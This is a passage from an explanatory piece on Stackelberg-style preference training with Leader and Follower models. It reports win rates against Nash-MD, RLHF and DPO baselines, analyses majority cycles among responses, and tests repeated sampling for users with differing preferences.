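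The researchers trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both Leader and Follower. They fitted five reward models to HelpSteer2 ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each reward model counted for one vote in every comparison, with simpler and shorter answers winning on the last two. By this measure, the Leader won 50.3 percent of comparisons with a Nash-MD model, effectively a tie. The Follower won 59.4 percent, but it needs two answers for each prompt where Nash-MD needs one. Nash-MD beat an RLHF model 60.7 percent of the time.

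A larger run started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and did not include an NLHF baseline. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, the Leader won 35 percent of comparisons and the Follower won 45 percent. A model that others had trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimization won 33 percent. The Follower was worse than that model at following checkable instructions, with 62 percent correct compared with 75 percent.

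### Cycles and variety in the outputs

In the Stackelberg experiments, the researchers also checked for majority cycles among language models' answers. For each test prompt, they took 20 responses, five from each of four models, and had the five-vote judge compare every pair. The majorities contained at least one cycle on 57 percent of prompts.

That is far from the share of prompts where an equilibrium would mix. A cycle affects the solution only if no response beats all its members, and the researchers counted cycles, not prompts without a Condorcet winner. Most of the cyclic prompts had fewer than ten cycles. A cycle through six or more responses always comes with at least ten cycles, so on those prompts each cyclic group contains at most five of the 20 responses and could be anywhere in the order. If the five votes had been independent random rankings, an average of about 79 of the 1,140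 sets of three responses per prompt would form a cycle, so nearly every prompt would have one. The voters are also five equally weighted qualities of an answer, and people may care much more about correctness than brevity.

The same researchers tested whether repeated sampling helps users with different tastes. They picked one of the five qualities at random to stand for a user, drew several responses from a model, and kept the one that scored highest on that quality. With more samples, the advantage of the RLHF and Nash-MD models over the starting model became negligible, while the model trained with a Leader and a Follower kept its advantage.
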